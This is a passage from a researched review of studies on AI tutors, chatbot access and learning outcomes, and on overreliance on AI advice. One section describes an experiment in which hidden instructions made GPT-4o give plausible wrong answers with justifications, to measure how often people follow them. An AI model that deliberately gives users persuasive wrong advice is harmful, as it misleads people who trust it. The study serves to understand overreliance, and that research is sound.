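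The three easy problems at the start showed no significant difference between any of these groups, so they were evidently too crude a measure to rule out such differences. People who asked for hints may likewise have been better at fractions, or keener to learn, than people who asked for answers. Participants were randomly assigned only to the AI group or the control group, and that comparison shows an average loss of 6 points.

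Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their participants rather than relying on self-reports. Four developers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent, close to the control group. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 percent. Four who kept asking the AI to check or repair their code had the lowest average, 24 percent. They asked many questions and took the longest, so a long conversation doesn't prove that the user is thinking. With groups this small, one or two people could have changed the order. Contractor and Reyes found a similar divide between undergraduates who asked for explanations and those who had the AI write their text.

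*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used larger samples. In the study, 139 people played the end of a Connect Four game and 111 played the end of an Othello game, with help from an assistant based on GPT-5.5. The assistant knew the best next move and was allowed to reveal it. An Othello player might tell the assistant, "I want this square, but it could give away the corner", or might just ask where to play. The players then faced similar positions alone.

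Players who thought aloud like this tended to do better later (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), while those who asked for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). Players also tended to play better unaided if the assistant had explained the position to them (0.23), and worse if it had told them the next move (−0.24). These results overlap, because a player who asks for a move usually gets one.

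The correlations are modest, and ability could explain part of them, since a player who understands the position has more to say about it. Li and colleagues excluded self-described skilled players. Their only measures of the remaining players' ability before the AI help were that self-rating, the first move, and the player's confidence in it. They present their results as associations, not as effects of the behaviours.

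### Minutes of use and months of use

In three of the studies Fan reviews, researchers randomly assigned the type of help, and in several others they randomly assigned access to AI. No study randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. There is therefore good evidence that easy access to answers can lower later scores, but the evidence that it does so by reducing people's own thinking is mostly correlational.

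Most of these experiments were also short. The fractions and reading sessions took about 15 minutes, and participants were tested immediately afterwards. The programmers took their quiz minutes after finishing their code. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make them stronger or weaker. Someone who uses AI every day might lose the habit of working alone, or might learn when not to use it.

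Fan cites a 2025 trial by Barcaui with 120 participants. On a surprise test 45 days later, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had studied in traditional ways. This suggests the loss can last, but it doesn't show what happens to people who keep using the chatbot.

To study this, researchers have mostly had to rely on records of ordinary use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts practise differently, in a way consistent with AI use, but cautions that its field tests don't establish that AI caused the change. Fan also describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised work. This pattern would be expected if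 many students were copying answers, but ChatGPT reached everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparable group without it.

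## How tutors that withhold answers are built and what they add

Guarded tutors and Socratic assistants help students without giving them the answer. Typically, the student attempts the problem first. The tutor then identifies the error and replies with a question, a hint or a worked step. It gives more help if the student is still stuck, and the student then has to solve a similar problem alone.

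### One fraction problem

Suppose a girl has to add 1/2 and 1/3 and asks the tutor for the answer. The tutor tells her to try it first, and she writes 2/5. She has probably added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, so the tutor asks, "You started with a half and added something. Is 2/5 more than a half, or less?" She sees that it is less, so 2/5 must be wrong, but she doesn't know what else to do. The tutor suggests cutting both fractions into pieces of the same size and asks how many sixths make a half. She writes 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. Then the tutor gives her 1/4 + 2/5 with no hints. If she gets 13/20, she can do this kind of problem on her own, at least that day.

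Her first attempt was practice in itself, and it showed the tutor where she went wrong. But students may not make an attempt if the tutor only asks for one. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI tools given to students in a proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon University. One commented on homework only after the student had submitted a written proof. The other was a chatbot told to ask Socratic questions and not to give final answers or whole proof steps. One student replied to its questions with "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot supplied the next step. The student then wrote "Tell me the answer", and it supplied the factorisation that the proof needed. Designers can also demand too much work up front. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* that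 students who had to read on their own before using an AI tutor did worse than those with unrestricted access.

A good Socratic question depends on a correct diagnosis. The girl's mistake was easy to diagnose because 2/5 is what people get when they add tops and bottoms, but mistakes in longer work are harder to identify. One of the Carnegie Mellon students was counting the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks. After choosing the jacks, the student chose three different ranks for the other cards and a suit for each. This method misses hands such as two jacks, two kings and a ten, so it gives 84,480 hands instead of 103,776. The chatbot suggested that the student had counted some hands more than once, so the student looked for duplicates that didn't exist. The chatbot ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models would make fewer such mistakes.

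The tutor also has to choose between asking, hinting and explaining. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) compared replies written under different instructions for 150 moments when chemistry students had got stuck. A model told only to act as a tutor gave a direct answer about half the time. When also told to guide the student and not give the answer, the model asked a question every time and never offered even a partial hint. A tutor with a detailed teaching protocol varied its replies much more, and 39 percent of them included a hint or part of the answer.

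One student thought the average atomic mass of a mixture of two isotopes was greater than the mass of either isotope. The model that couldn't give answers asked how to write the fraction of each isotope. The tutor with the detailed protocol explained that an average must lie between the two masses, then asked how to use that fact. Such differences may not be due entirely to the protocol, because that tutor's replies came from GPT-4o and the others from GPT-5.6.

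### When the student stays stuck

The fraction exchange goes wrong if the girl doesn't know how sixths relate to a half. A tutor that can only ask questions might ask what the 2 in 1/2 means, then what "equal pieces" means, and get "I don't know" each time.

Ahtisham and colleagues found signs of this problem in the records of 1,260 sessions with the chemistry tutor. When students first got stuck, their next message was completely correct 40 percent of the time. Once they had been stuck for six or more messages in a row, the figure was 19 percent. After a scripted question failed, asking another one led to a correct reply 28 percent of the time, while addressing the student's error did so 40 percent of the time. In a fifth of the sessions, the student left before reaching the calculations. The tutor had often kept those students on identifying the concepts involved in the problem.

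These patterns come from ordinary use, so they don't prove that explaining the error works better. Students who stay stuck for six messages are probably weaker than those who recover after two, and the tutor adapted its replies to what each student wrote. A correct next message also doesn't prove that the student learned, since the tutor may have supplied most of the answer.

Students who already understand can find the questions tiresome. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on Eedi's mathematics platform in five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted Socratic messages, and a human tutor approved or rewrote each one before the student saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Their most common reason for editing, given for 44 percent of the edits,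 was to adjust the pace so that students didn't become exasperated. One tutor described how LearnLM would ask a child to dig deeper into a correct answer, and the child would reply, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

A student can keep asking for hints until only trivial work is left. One who waits until the tutor has written 3/6 + 2/6 only has to add 3 and 2. NUMI, a practice platform that Oreopoulos and colleagues built for middle-school mathematics, has a "Help me get started" button that makes this harder. The button offers two possible first steps, one of them based on a common misconception, and the student can't use it again until they have attempted two more questions. A student who guesses will still pick the right step half the time.

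When a student stays stuck, Ahtisham and colleagues recommend that the tutor move from questions to feedback on the specific error, and then to worked steps if necessary. The fresh problem at the end then matters more, because it is the only part of the exchange that shows whether the student can solve a problem without the explanation.

### Results with the tutor and without it

Students can easily skip that last problem unless the software requires it. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested such a requirement with more than 6,000 students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who used NUMI for one class period. They randomly assigned each student to practise with or without the AI tutor, and randomly chose which students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a requirement they call mastery. Students without the AI saw a full worked solution after each mistake.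 Students with the AI worked through the solution step by step with the tutor after their first mistake, then alternated between the two kinds of help after later mistakes.

Without AI, the mastery rule led students to practice more, but a week later they did no better than students who had been free to move on. In the first exercise, they completed 4.6 more questions but gave only 1.2 more correct answers, so they got about three-quarters of the extra questions wrong. The share who reached three correct answers in a row rose by 29 percentage points, but some may have done so by guessing or through familiarity with the question type.

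Adding the AI tutor to the mastery rule made students 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer. But reaching it took them nearly three minutes longer, and fewer of them got as far as the fifth question. The figures on recovery from mistakes are less reliable than a comparison of whole groups, because the AI also affected which students made mistakes and when. Some of the improvement came from the help button, which students could use before they answered.

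The test a week later had four questions, two on the topic the student had practised and two on another topic. On the practised question from the first exercise, 40.2 percent of mastery students with AI answered correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it. If the tutor had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 or 7 percent of the time. On the matching question from the other topic, the two groups did essentially the same. Without the mastery rule, the AI had almost no effect on test results.

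The gain of about 3 points is roughly 0.06 SD, below Kraft's median for education programmes. However, it came from a single class period and is close to the 4 points that students with neither AI nor the mastery rule gained from practising the topic at all. The comparison was also demanding, because students without AI had to attempt each question too and then saw how to solve it. The trial therefore measured what a guided conversation adds to a worked solution, which may be only a little once the student has made a real attempt.

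The Carnegie Mellon course provides a longer test of whether better work with AI leads to better work alone. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 75 students to receive the two AI tools after the first midterm exam and 78 to receive them after the second. While only the early group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.6 points higher than the later group's, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5. After adjustment, the early group scored 2.5 points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so any benefit was probably small. However, the later group may have used other chatbots for homework, because the course restricted outside help only in exams.

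Once everyone had both tools, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a 3-point lower score on the third midterm, while use of the homework-feedback tool had no reliable association with scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that teachers should not use a chatbot as a tutor, and suggest exploring tools that require students to make an attempt first. The second suggestion is sensible, but the evidence against chatbots is weaker than their recommendation implies, because students received both tools at once and chose how much to use each. Less confident students sent more messages. The analysis adjusts for confidence and the previous exam, but a student who found the newest material hard would also have asked more questions and scored lower.

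### Comparisons with human teaching and printed questions

The Eedi trial compared LearnLM with pre-written hints and with human tutors. Its 165 students, aged 13 to 15, worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, one group saw a pre-written hint about their mistake. The other group entered a chat, where the platform randomly gave them either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. LearnLM's prompt explained the misconception behind the wrong answer, so the model had little diagnosing to do.

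| Share of students succeeding | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any follow-up question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of unaided performance, because students answered a new question on a new topic before receiving any help with it. LearnLM's advantage over hints fell from 28 points on the repeated question to 10 points on the new one, and human tutors' advantage over hints fell from 26 points to 4.5. Most of the apparent benefit of tutoring was therefore specific to the question the student and tutor had just discussed.

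LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the new topic, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The supervised version was probably at least as good as a human tutor, and the evidence that it was better is only suggestive. The trial also doesn't show how LearnLM would have done unsupervised, with nobody to stop it from asking too many questions.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared classes in an introductory physics course at Harvard with an AI tutor that Kestin had built for the course. *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes the tutor's design. In the first week, half of the 194 students attended a lesson in class and the other half studied the material at home with the tutor. In the second week, they swapped. Students averaged 4.4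 on a test of the content after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes. Their gains with the tutor were about double their gains in class, and they took less time.

The classes were a stronger comparison than lectures would have been, because students worked on problems with their classmates while the instructor gave feedback. The tutor used the same activities and feedback notes. But the AI lesson also let students work at home, at their own pace and with individual feedback, and any of these could have helped.

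The Harvard tutor also revealed answers eventually. According to The Hechinger Report, its instructions were to first encourage students to think and try the problem themselves. It taught new material in place of a class, whereas GPT Tutor in Turkey helped students practise something their teacher had just reviewed. Students probably have more to gain from good explanations when a topic is new to them.

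Neither of these trials shows whether the benefit of a Socratic assistant comes from the AI or from the questions. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) tested this with 270 secondary-school students, who had to decide how a community should respond to climate change. A third of them investigated the problem with a Socratic assistant that pressed them for evidence, raised objections and refused to make the decision. Another third did the same investigation with printed questions that matched the assistant's as closely as possible, and the rest had ordinary lessons.

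Gousopoulos scored the students' written decisions on a scale from 7 to 28, before and after the lessons. The AI group gained 6.0 points, the group with printed questions gained 4.6, and the group with ordinary lessons gained 2.6. Printed questions therefore produced about 60 percent of the AI group's advantage over ordinary lessons. The assistant's extra benefit was largest in planning how to monitor the results of a decision, where it could follow up on what each student had written. Students who checked the assistant's claims against the sources more often gained more, but they may have been more diligent anyway.

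This study is the most relevant of these to everyday judgment, but its findings are among the least secure. The researcher assigned whole classes to the three conditions, and only the AI group received a briefing on how to check claims. The final test came soon after the lessons and scored the same seven steps the two investigating groups had practised. Unusually, none of the 1,890 pairs of before-and-after ratings showed a decline. Some ratings would normally drop even if the teaching worked, because students have off days and scorers are not perfectly consistent.

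### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

AI companies now offer similar tutoring to anyone with an account. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that guides users through a problem step by step. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), study mode asks questions, gives hints, and tells students who ask outright for the answer that working it out is a better way to learn. At launch, it was a set of instructions added to the ordinary model, and OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude the same year, also based on guiding questions. Google's Guided Learning in Gemini combines questions with step-by-step support and feedback.

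Students at home can switch to an ordinary chatbot when the questions annoy them. In most of these trials, students couldn't do that during lessons, so results from supervised classrooms may overstate how well the same modes work when students use them alone.

OpenAI has tested its approach in a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* calls the early results encouraging, with the analysis still under way. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* calls them mixed, because only the microeconomics students did better than those using traditional methods.

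The evidence for Gemini is stronger. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half of the classes were assigned to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons, while the rest continued with their regular lessons (Google, *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*). The classes assigned to Guided Learning finished 0.26 SD ahead, a large effect on Kraft's scale. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) have registered another trial, in science lessons at schools in India (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*).

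The result from Sierra Leone suggests that lessons with a guarded tutor can teach more than ordinary lessons. Like the Turkish trial, this one didn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because its control classes had no AI lessons.

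## Trials in which open access taught as much or more

Several randomised trials don't fit the pattern suggested by the Turkish trial and the fraction experiments, that chatbots harm learning when they give answers and help when they ask questions. In some of these trials, students with an ordinary chatbot learned more than students without one. In others, students learned no more from a tutor that withheld answers than from a chatbot that gave them.

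### Ordinary ChatGPT in a timed assignment

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as blockchain or carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All received a short introductory text and could search the web. One group could also use AI, including a ChatGPT account that ran GPT-4o, and the other could not. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote a new essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect either.

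In the table, essay scores are out of 10, and the figures for AI access are the control average plus the estimated effect.

| | No AI | AI access | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test, same day | 56.3% | 63.5% | 0.28 SD |
| Test, a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 0.21 SD |
| Essay written during the assignment | 5.50 | 5.96 | 0.34 SD |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 4.47 | 4.79 | 0.24 SD |

The gain on the later test could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and the later essay result is about as uncertain, so a lasting benefit is likely but not firmly established. The test advantage fell by almost half, from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points. It fell less in standard deviations only because scores varied less on the second test.

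Part of the same-day gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit using unauthorised help during the first test. Without the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported cheating in the second session and proctors saw none, so the later results don't have this problem.

The average also combines different ways of using ChatGPT. A research assistant read the chat logs and found that 46 students had asked it to explain concepts or comment on their work, 7 had asked it to do the writing, and 20 had done both. The seven who had ChatGPT write for them submitted essays rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later scored 0.14 SD below the control group's. The 46 who asked only for explanations or comments scored 0.34 SD above the control group on the first test and 0.24 SD above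 it on the second, not a significant decline.

This fits the pattern among the programmers and the people who did fractions, but it is based on seven students who chose to have ChatGPT write for them. That count is uncertain, because when Contractor and Reyes had an AI model label the same conversations, it put 18 students in that group.

### A tutoring gain and two losses from delegation

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model of a student who divides effort between research, *r*, and writing, *w*. Both produce knowledge, *K*, and the quality of the essay, *Q*, depends on the writing and on what the student knows. In the simplest version, every unit counts equally:

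*K* = *r* + *w*, and *Q* = *w* + *K*.

The student values knowledge and a good essay but finds each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The student therefore chooses *r* and *w* to maximize *K* + *Q* − (*r*² + *w*²)/2. This gives *r* = 2 and *w* = 3, so *K* = 5.

Now suppose an AI tutor explains confusing passages, so that each unit of research yields 1.5 units of knowledge. A student who still writes the essay finds research more worthwhile and raises *r* to 3. Knowledge rises to 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5.

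If the student has the AI write the essay, nothing the student does affects its quality. The student's only reason to work is then the value of knowledge, so *r* falls to 1.5, *w* falls to 1, and knowledge is 3.25, less than the student would have learned without AI.

Tutoring would have added 2.5 units to this student's knowledge if the student had written the essay. Delegation removes the 3 units the student would have gained by working on the essay without AI. It also removes 1.25 units of the tutoring gain, because a student who does less research learns less from the tutor. The net change in knowledge is 2.5 − 3 − 1.25 = −1.75 units. With these numbers, a student who delegates breaks even only if the AI doubles how much the student learns from each unit of research.

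The researchers built the model to account for results they already had, so it is not independent evidence, but it shows how open access can raise average scores in one class and lower them in another, depending on how many students delegate. In the model, students are more likely to delegate when the AI writes better essays, and less likely when it explains better or when they care more about learning. Newer chatbots write and explain better than GPT-4o did, so the model can't be used to predict whether they will do students more good or harm.

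### Reading first, then the tutor

Fischer and colleagues tested a limit on when students could use an AI tutor, not on what it would tell them. At the Technical University of Berlin, 334 students had 25 minutes to study a passage from an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third read alone for ten minutes and then had the tutor for the remaining fifteen. Students could not take notes or leave early, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer on the unaided test.

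The researchers had predicted that reading first would work best. Instead, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 SD above the textbook group, while those who had to read first scored 0.13 SD above it, which was not a significant gain. The 0.21 SD gap between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

Both groups had the same tutor, which answered whatever they asked, so the trial didn't compare hints with answers, and its result isn't evidence against Socratic questioning. The group that read first also had ten fewer minutes with the tutor, so the trial can't separate the effect of delaying help from the effect of having less of it.

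Waiting may have hurt because students' questions went unanswered while they read. In the chat logs, students with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes on average before their first message, then asked more as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor appeared, and Fischer and colleagues think their questions had piled up. A student who misses a definition on the first page may struggle with every page after it, when one quick question would have been enough.

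When asked afterwards how long someone should read before turning to the tutor, the students said 15 to 17 minutes on average, which was longer than the delay in the trial.

### Fourteen trials with unaided tests

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 24 estimates from 14 other studies. They included only randomised experiments with at least 50 participants, all students, and an unaided test. The control group had to work without AI or a special alternative such as human tutoring or structured hints. Each study also had to report an effect in standard deviations and its margin of error, or enough information to calculate both. The average effect was 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), nearly twice Kraft's median for education programmes.

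The studies behind the figure tested very different kinds of AI help, so it does not estimate the effect of open access. They covered ordinary chatbots, AI hints on physics homework, teacher-led sessions in Nigeria and the Guided Learning lessons in Sierra Leone. The inclusion criteria also excluded the fraction experiments, whose participants were general online volunteers, and the trial with professional programmers, both of which had found losses.

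At least one of the benchmark's entries is probably too high. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which 107 and 69 German university students were taught Python. The benchmark lists gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD from access to ChatGPT. These match the raw gaps in final scores, but the ChatGPT groups had already scored higher on a test before the lesson. Adjusting for this and other differences reduces the gains to about 0.09 and 0.20 SD, neither statistically significant.

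Five of the 14 studies had a group with open access to AI, a group with guided or restricted access, and a group without AI. The table compares the unaided test scores of the two AI groups with those of the group without AI.

| Trial | Guidance or restriction | Open access | Guided or restricted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| School mathematics, Turkey | Hints only, with teachers' notes | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD |
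| Programming, Munich | Hints only | −0.01 SD | −0.07 SD |
| Economics, Berlin | Ten minutes of reading first | 0.34 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | Written advice on using AI to learn | 0.04 SD | −0.12 SD |
| Construction engineering | A structured sequence of prompts | 0.09 SD | 0.86 SD |

Open access came out ahead in three trials and the guided version in two, though the gaps in Munich and Nottingham could be due to chance. Guidance had the largest lead by far, but in a trial of only 95 students. Contractor and Reyes also describe two guidance experiments outside the benchmark. Written guidance raised later scores by 0.22 SD in one, and requiring students to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 SD in the other. "Guidance" covers so many designs that success with one is little evidence that another will work.

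### Hints and full answers in programming courses

The Munich trial is the closest of these to a direct comparison of hints and answers. Students in an introductory course at the Technical University of Munich had 90 minutes to write a program that splits a long sum into parts and computes them at the same time. One group used Iris, a tutor that gives hints and withholds full solutions. Another used ChatGPT, and a third had only ordinary web resources. Iris' *Study Results*, a page by the tutor's developers, reports average exercise scores of 72 percent with ChatGPT, 58 percent with Iris and 30 percent without AI. All three groups improved on the unaided knowledge test afterwards, and they did not differ significantly on that test or in how well they understood code.

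*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) did not find that students learned less with ChatGPT than with Iris, although its summary warns that unrestricted AI is a "comfort trap" that hides weaker engagement and less learning. Students found ChatGPT easier to use and more helpful than Iris. Iris raised students' self-reported motivation compared with having no AI, but the difference between Iris and ChatGPT was not significant.

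The analysis covers only 275 of the 452 participants, so exclusions may have skewed the comparison, as they probably did in the first fraction experiment. The researchers also didn't test anyone later.

A longer comparison at Delft University of Technology was too small to show whether scaffolded AI teaches more than open access. Azimi (2026), in *AI Literacy over Tool Design*, randomly assigned 33 master's students to use either a scaffolded coach or any AI tools they liked for seven weeks. The coach gave up to 25 hints per session and wrote no code. The two groups did equally well on assignments and made similar gains on a test of concepts. But by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a trial with about 16 students per group can reliably detect only a difference of around 1 SD or more, and Azimi reports no significance tests. The assignments may also have measured assisted performance, since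 the marking scheme covered responsible use of AI.

The coach's limit on hints didn't work as intended. Some students spent most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones, while others finished with most of theirs unused. A few looked at the screens of classmates who had open access. In both groups, students who had made their own rules, such as writing a solution before asking AI to check it, did better on assignments, though they may have been better students to begin with.

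Pooling more studies hasn't given a clear answer either. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined ten studies of programming students and found a statistically insignificant average gain of 0.14 SD (measured as Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples). In the studies that allowed AI in the final exam, the gain was 0.76 SD. In those that did not, the estimate was −0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. That range includes both the loss from GPT Base in Turkey and the gain at Middlebury a week later. Only four of the ten studies were experiments.

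### When open access helps

Open access seems to help most when students use the AI to understand material and have no finished answer to copy, or when they spend the time they save on more study. The trials also differ in what students were rewarded for and how much they already knew, which may also explain the results. Researchers have partly tested the effect of copying, but the other explanations rest on comparisons between trials or students that differ in other ways too.

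Students in Berlin read a text and asked the tutor about it, so they had no answers to copy, and the tutor couldn't take the test for them. In Turkey, students could complete the whole practice task by copying. GPT Tutor, the guarded version, made copying harder and removed the loss. That comparison was randomised, but GPT Tutor also had the teachers' notes, which may also have helped.

In Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment, the laboratory's software unintentionally blocked copying and pasting, so they ran a second one in which it worked. Requests for solutions rose from 42 to 64 percent of students' messages to ChatGPT, and requests for explanations fell from 31 to 18 percent. The ChatGPT group solved 1.2 more practice exercises than the control group when copying was blocked and 3.7 more when it was allowed. In the second experiment, the ChatGPT group's unaided scores still improved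 slightly more than the control group's. Students weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, which took place three weeks apart, but easier copying didn't produce a loss like the one in Turkey.

Fixed study time may explain this. The lesson lasted 45 minutes and had 24 parts, each on a new point. Nobody could start the test early, so a student who copied one answer had more time for the next topic. In an exploratory analysis, Lehmann and colleagues found that students who asked for solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, and these effects may have roughly cancelled out. The Turkish students were practising topics their teacher had just reviewed, so copying a solution didn't help them reach new material.

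Students who can stop early may not spend the saved time learning. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 people who programmed with AI to 26 who programmed without it. On one task, the group without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and the AI group for 5.9. Right after the session, 85 percent of the group without AI could accurately recall a line of code, compared with 48 percent of the AI group, and the AI group still remembered less 48 hours later. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses associated with AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored just as well. None of these studies randomly assigned students to fixed or free study time, so the role of time remains a hypothesis.

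The effect of incentives is also untested. The trials in Berlin and the Python experiments paid students for correct answers on the unaided test, whereas Liu and colleagues paid the same whatever the score. But the Turkish exam counted towards grades, and open access still did harm. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for their first essay as well as for their test answers, which gave them a reason to have AI write the essay, but most did not. A trial could test this by paying some students for their practice work and others only for their unaided work.

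The evidence on prior skill is mixed. In the Python experiments, ChatGPT seemed to help students who already knew more and harm those who knew less. In Berlin, the tutor seemed to help mainly students who had scored low on an earlier test, although the difference between weaker and stronger students was not statistically significant. Self-control may matter more than knowledge. Berlin students who cared little about avoiding boredom gained 0.50 SD from the tutor, while those who cared more gained almost nothing. Fischer and colleagues call these subgroup results only suggestive, because they made several comparisons with few students in each.

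## Making people decide before they see the AI's answer

In the Berlin trial, making students read before they could use the AI tutor brought no benefit. Designers of software that advises people on decisions have a different reason to delay the AI's advice, which is that people often accept it even when it is wrong. Researchers call this overreliance. One remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think first, for example by requiring their own judgment before the AI's advice appears. The man with the herbal tea would have to write down whether he thinks the study supports the claim before he could read the assistant's verdict.

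Deciding before seeing the AI's answer might help people notice when that answer is wrong. It might also make them better at judging later claims without an assistant. Most experiments on forcing have measured only whether people catch errors while they are using the AI.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured overreliance with seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but many people say 20. In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory. A third had no help, and the rest could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always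 with a short justification.

People without AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when the AI's advice was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles for which participants never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed right advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent.

Following the chatbot may have been reasonable. If people behaved the same way whatever its error rate, access to it would raise their average score as long as it was right on more than about 36 percent of the puzzles. Overreliance is a problem because people don't distinguish well between good and bad advice, so a remedy that only makes them reject more advice could leave them worse off.

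Participants also had little sense of when the chatbot had misled them. About half of its advice was wrong, but those with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without.

In another experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave paid about half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. The feedback meant they could find out that the chatbot made mistakes, and according to research that Trattner reviews, people tend to check an aid's advice more once they have seen it fail.

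Even so, wrong advice seems to have lowered their accuracy just as much. On the one puzzle everyone solved without the chatbot, accuracy was 64 percent in the paid group and 42 percent in the control group. On puzzles with wrong advice, it was 46 and 31 percent. Accuracy was therefore about 19 points lower with wrong advice in the paid group and about 12 points lower in the control group. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that money and feedback made the gap smaller.

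### Why explanations often fail to help

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely use an AI's explanations to spot flaws in its reasoning, because examining every explanation takes effort. They instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Shaw and Nave's participants usually accepted the wrong answers even though each came with a justification they could have checked.

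*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A reader can quickly confirm that a $2.10 notebook and a 10-cent pen cost $2.20 together and differ by $2. The statement that a tea prevents heart disease because it lowered patients' blood pressure is harder to check. The reader has to find out what the study measured and then decide whether that is enough to support the claim, which is most of the work of judging it.

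### Three ways to hold back the answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis help stop doctors from settling on the first idea that fits. Teaching clinicians to use such strategies on their own has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases after learning about common thinking errors and how to counter them. It also describes a study in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

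Buçinca and colleagues built the forcing into the software, so users didn't have to remember to do it themselves. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each ingredient from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI suggested an answer, which was right for three-quarters of the meals.

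In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave an estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for each of its four proposed replacements. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

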